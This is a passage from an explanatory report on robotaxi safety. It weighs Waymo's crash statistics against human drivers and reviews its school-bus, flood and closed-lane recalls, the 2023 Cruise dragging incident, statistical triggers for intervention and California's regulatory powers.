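These reductions are very large, and the crashes counted include those that other people caused. Chance can't explain the reductions. The correction for unreported crashes doesn't explain them either, because without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by crash type and city. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end collisions, which make up almost half of its injury crashes, it had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Waymo's injury crash rate is about the same in San Francisco and Phoenix, but the human baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the reduction there is much bigger.

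Waymo's own staff made this comparison, although they used peer-reviewed methods and published the data for others to check. The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. It dealt with the reporting problem by adjusting the robotaxi figures instead of the human ones. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all the robotaxi companies and judged 78 percent too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police.

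That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60 to 75 percent). Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often. Other drivers ran into the back of them 40 percent less often, but that result could be due to chance. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

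The study supports Waymo's main claim, though it relies on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for the same test, and no national rule requires it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the share of crashes of each type. Its results fit Waymo's large improvement at intersections, but the method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

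Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring about 2.8 deaths, and a fleet with exactly that rate would still have a 6 percent chance of causing none. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries so that a vehicle wouldn't look safer if it killed people instead of injuring them. Its vehicles had three crashes involving death or serious injury where human drivers would have had 58, which is encouraging. But Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdrew it, and a good past average can't rule that out.

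### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo says it uses this average because it wants to know how its cars change the streets as they are. If a tenth of driving is ten times as dangerous as the rest, as in the earlier example, careful drivers would have about 2 injury crashes per million miles instead of the average 3.8. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about two-thirds lower. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare with either average or careful drivers, but add that crashing less than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

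Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, so they have fewer people in them to injure. In the insurers' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody aboard when they crashed. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty seats aren't the main reason for the drop in injury crashes, though they may well explain a little of it.

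Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human baseline covers the same kind of road, so the comparison is fair for those streets, but it can't be extended to rural highways or snow. It also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The baseline isn't adjusted for time of day, which probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo if it does more of its driving late at night, when people crash more often.

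Waymo also adds up miles from all its software since 2020, although Koopman points out that each update weakens the earlier evidence. Waymo defends this by noting that recent miles dominate the total and that separate groups would be too small to analyze, as in earlier research on automatic braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for judging the program as a whole, but it doesn't help determine whether the latest update made the cars worse.

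Cheap rides could also increase total driving. Waymo replies that driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit. If robotaxis replaced only human-driven cars, it would have to rise even more, because with a crash rate 82 percent lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every mile they replaced. But some robotaxi trips replace a bus ride or a walk, and those add crashes from the first mile.

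### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past buses showing these signals. No car hit anyone, so none of these incidents appears in the crash comparison.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form in which Waymo declared the defect, traces the problem to a software release dated August 20. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's tests before the release hadn't exposed this effect, which arose from the combination of the new prediction software and the older feature, which hadn't caused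 this problem before.

Waymo's staff noticed the first known case on September 22, about a week after the wide rollout. In October they saw that the rate of cases had risen and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month after a video from Atlanta. Waymo began installing an urgent fix on November 5, finished on November 17, and in December recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. A software recall formally declares a safety defect but doesn't require taking the cars to a garage. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

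The Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents since the start of the school year. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. According to techyes, the district said Waymo had refused. Waymo believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

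On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's view that people are bad at this too. But remote assistance, a safeguard meant to help the car, had overruled a correct decision to stop, so a car could repeat the original mistake even with the software fixed.

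Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the earlier recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which says "a majority" of the known incidents happened after November 17, 2025, but doesn't give the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the query is not a finding against it. If Waymo had kept its cars away from Austin's school buses until they had gone a few weeks without an illegal pass, it would have learned of the remaining problem at much less risk to children.

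### Floodwater, closed lanes and police officers

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software responded incorrectly when the sensors detected deep water on fast roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect went back to March 2022, so Waymo had driven about 200 million miles before it recognized the problem. Most of those miles were in places where this hazard is rare.

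Waymo restored a safeguard the same day. It used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. Waymo was right to act without waiting to find out whether humans drive into floods more often, because narrowing the operating domain meant losing only a few trips.

On November 30, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had issued recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled by hand. Waymo's long experience on city streets is little help in predicting how its cars will handle a closed freeway, and a police officer's gestures vary more than a traffic light's signals. The federal government is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a 9-year-old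 in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

Koopman calls patterns like these "risk hot spots", meaning groups of incidents that share a feature. Waymo's fleet has several hot spots even though it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The averages are good evidence that its cars prevent injuries, but they don't justify leaving a known fault alone when a fix or a restriction would have little downside.

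### When six crashes happen instead of two

A company has to decide in advance how bad the results must be before it acts. Suppose it expects two injury crashes in the first million driverless miles and gets six. If crashes happen independently at the predicted rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or fewer is

e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24 + 2⁵/120) = 0.983

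Six or more would therefore happen by chance only about 1.7 percent of the time.

The chance that the cars are worse than predicted depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 98.3 percent. Suppose the company thought there was a 5 percent chance that the true rate was six crashes per million miles and a 95 percent chance that it was two. Six crashes are about 13 times as likely at the higher rate, so the company should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 41 percent. That doesn't prove the cars are worse than predicted, but the chance is far too high for the company to carry on as planned.

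The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. A company that runs the same check in ten cities, each with a million miles and two expected crashes, has a 15 percent chance of seeing at least one city reach six crashes even if nothing is wrong. Raising the trigger above six would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. If the true rate has doubled to four crashes per million miles, a trigger of six has only a 21 percent chance of being reached in the first million.

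| Trigger, in crashes per million miles | False alarm, if the true rate is 2 | Detection, if it is 4 | Detection, if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14 percent | 57 percent | 85 percent |
| 6 or more | 2 percent | 21 percent | 55 percent |

It makes sense to use both. At four crashes, the company would stop adding cars and investigate. At six, it would also restore a safeguard while the investigation continued, because waiting for certainty means more injuries. Waymo's fleet drove nearly 4 million miles a week in spring 2026. In a fleet that size, a rate of six injury crashes per million miles instead of two would mean about 16 more injury crashes each week.

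Which safeguard to restore depends on the six crashes:

- If they began after an update, the company can go back to the previous software.
- If most happened on one kind of road or in the rain, it can take that condition out of the operating domain.
- If other drivers hit the cars from behind while they were stopped, engineers should check whether the cars brake when nobody expects it. Blame is the wrong test here, as Koopman argues, because what matters is whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash.
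- If nobody can find a cause, or the injuries are severe, the company should bring back safety drivers or park the cars.

Bringing back safety drivers gets harder as a fleet grows. Staffing Waymo's 4,488 vehicles around the clock would take almost 19,000 people working 40-hour weeks. A company with a fleet that size could realistically supervise only a small part of it and would have to park or restrict the rest.

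Some events should trigger action the first time they happen. Waymo was right to act after a single car drove into a flood, because the car had detected the danger and kept going.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California DMV asked it to halve its fleet there after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed.

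On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which is often sensible after a minor crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

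Tests of whether a car can avoid a collision wouldn't have revealed this, because the worst mistake came after the first impact. That mistake also resembles Waymo's trouble with school buses. In both cases the developer had designed the car not to block the road, and the car moved when it should have stayed still.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play it in full, but that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the end. The firm also found that staff who knew about the dragging hadn't mentioned it. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report.

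On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later it stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash. Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix in spring 2024, first with people driving the cars manually and then with safety drivers supervising the software. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

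Engineers could describe the software fault and correct it within weeks. A regulator that trusted Cruise might have taken its cars off the road only until the fault was fixed. But regulators learn about most crashes from the company involved, and after October 3 the DMV couldn't be confident that it had enough facts to choose a milder measure. The general safety record offered little reassurance, because Cruise didn't publish enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate.

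### California's powers since 2026

In 2023 the California DMV asked a company to reduce its fleet, and the company did so. Under its 2026 rules, the DMV can order a reduction and limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive. The table lists the DMV's main powers, based on summaries by the DMV and the law firm Covington, with a suggested use for each.

| Power | How it works | Where it fits |
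|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Police report a traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours | One car passes a school bus |
| Information notice | The DMV demands details of violations or risky behavior | Several cars do it and nobody knows why |
| Emergency closure | Local officials close an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes | A fire or a flood |
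| Targeted restriction | The DMV limits fleet size, location, speed or weather | A fault that appears in known conditions |
| Suspension or revocation | The company loses its permission to operate | A fault with no known limits, or a company that hides information |

A limit on fleet size is simple but crude. If a fleet's crash rate has tripled, halving the fleet leaves one and a half times the predicted number of crashes. Suppose five of the six crashes in the example happened on wide, fast roads where the cars do a tenth of their driving. Closing those roads to them would remove five-sixths of the crashes and only a tenth of the service. To choose well between the two limits, the DMV needs to know where the crashes happened and how far the cars drove there. The new rules help because they require companies to report mileage, system failures, hard braking and stranded cars.

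The graduated powers also make it easier for officials to act early. When suspension is the only formal penalty, a regulator may hesitate to use it for a fault that has hurt nobody, and the company has more to lose by being frank. Austin's school district had none of these powers and could only ask Waymo to stay away at certain hours. Even in California, a district would have to persuade the DMV to act, because local officials can close areas only in emergencies.

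The rules let the DMV revoke a permit when a fleet poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the rules don't define the term. A company may therefore not know how many crashes would lead the DMV to revoke its permit. The DMV could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with each company on what would trigger revocation when it issues the permit.

Someone also has to decide when to lift a restriction, and mileage alone is a poor basis for that decision. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is back to two injury crashes per million miles, the example company would need 1.5 million miles without one. A hundred supervised cars driving 500 miles a week would take 30 weeks to drive that far, and even if the rate were exactly two, they would have only a 5 percent chance of avoiding an injury crash. The company would do better to show what caused the crashes, test the fix in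 the same situations, and return to the closed roads with a few cars at first.
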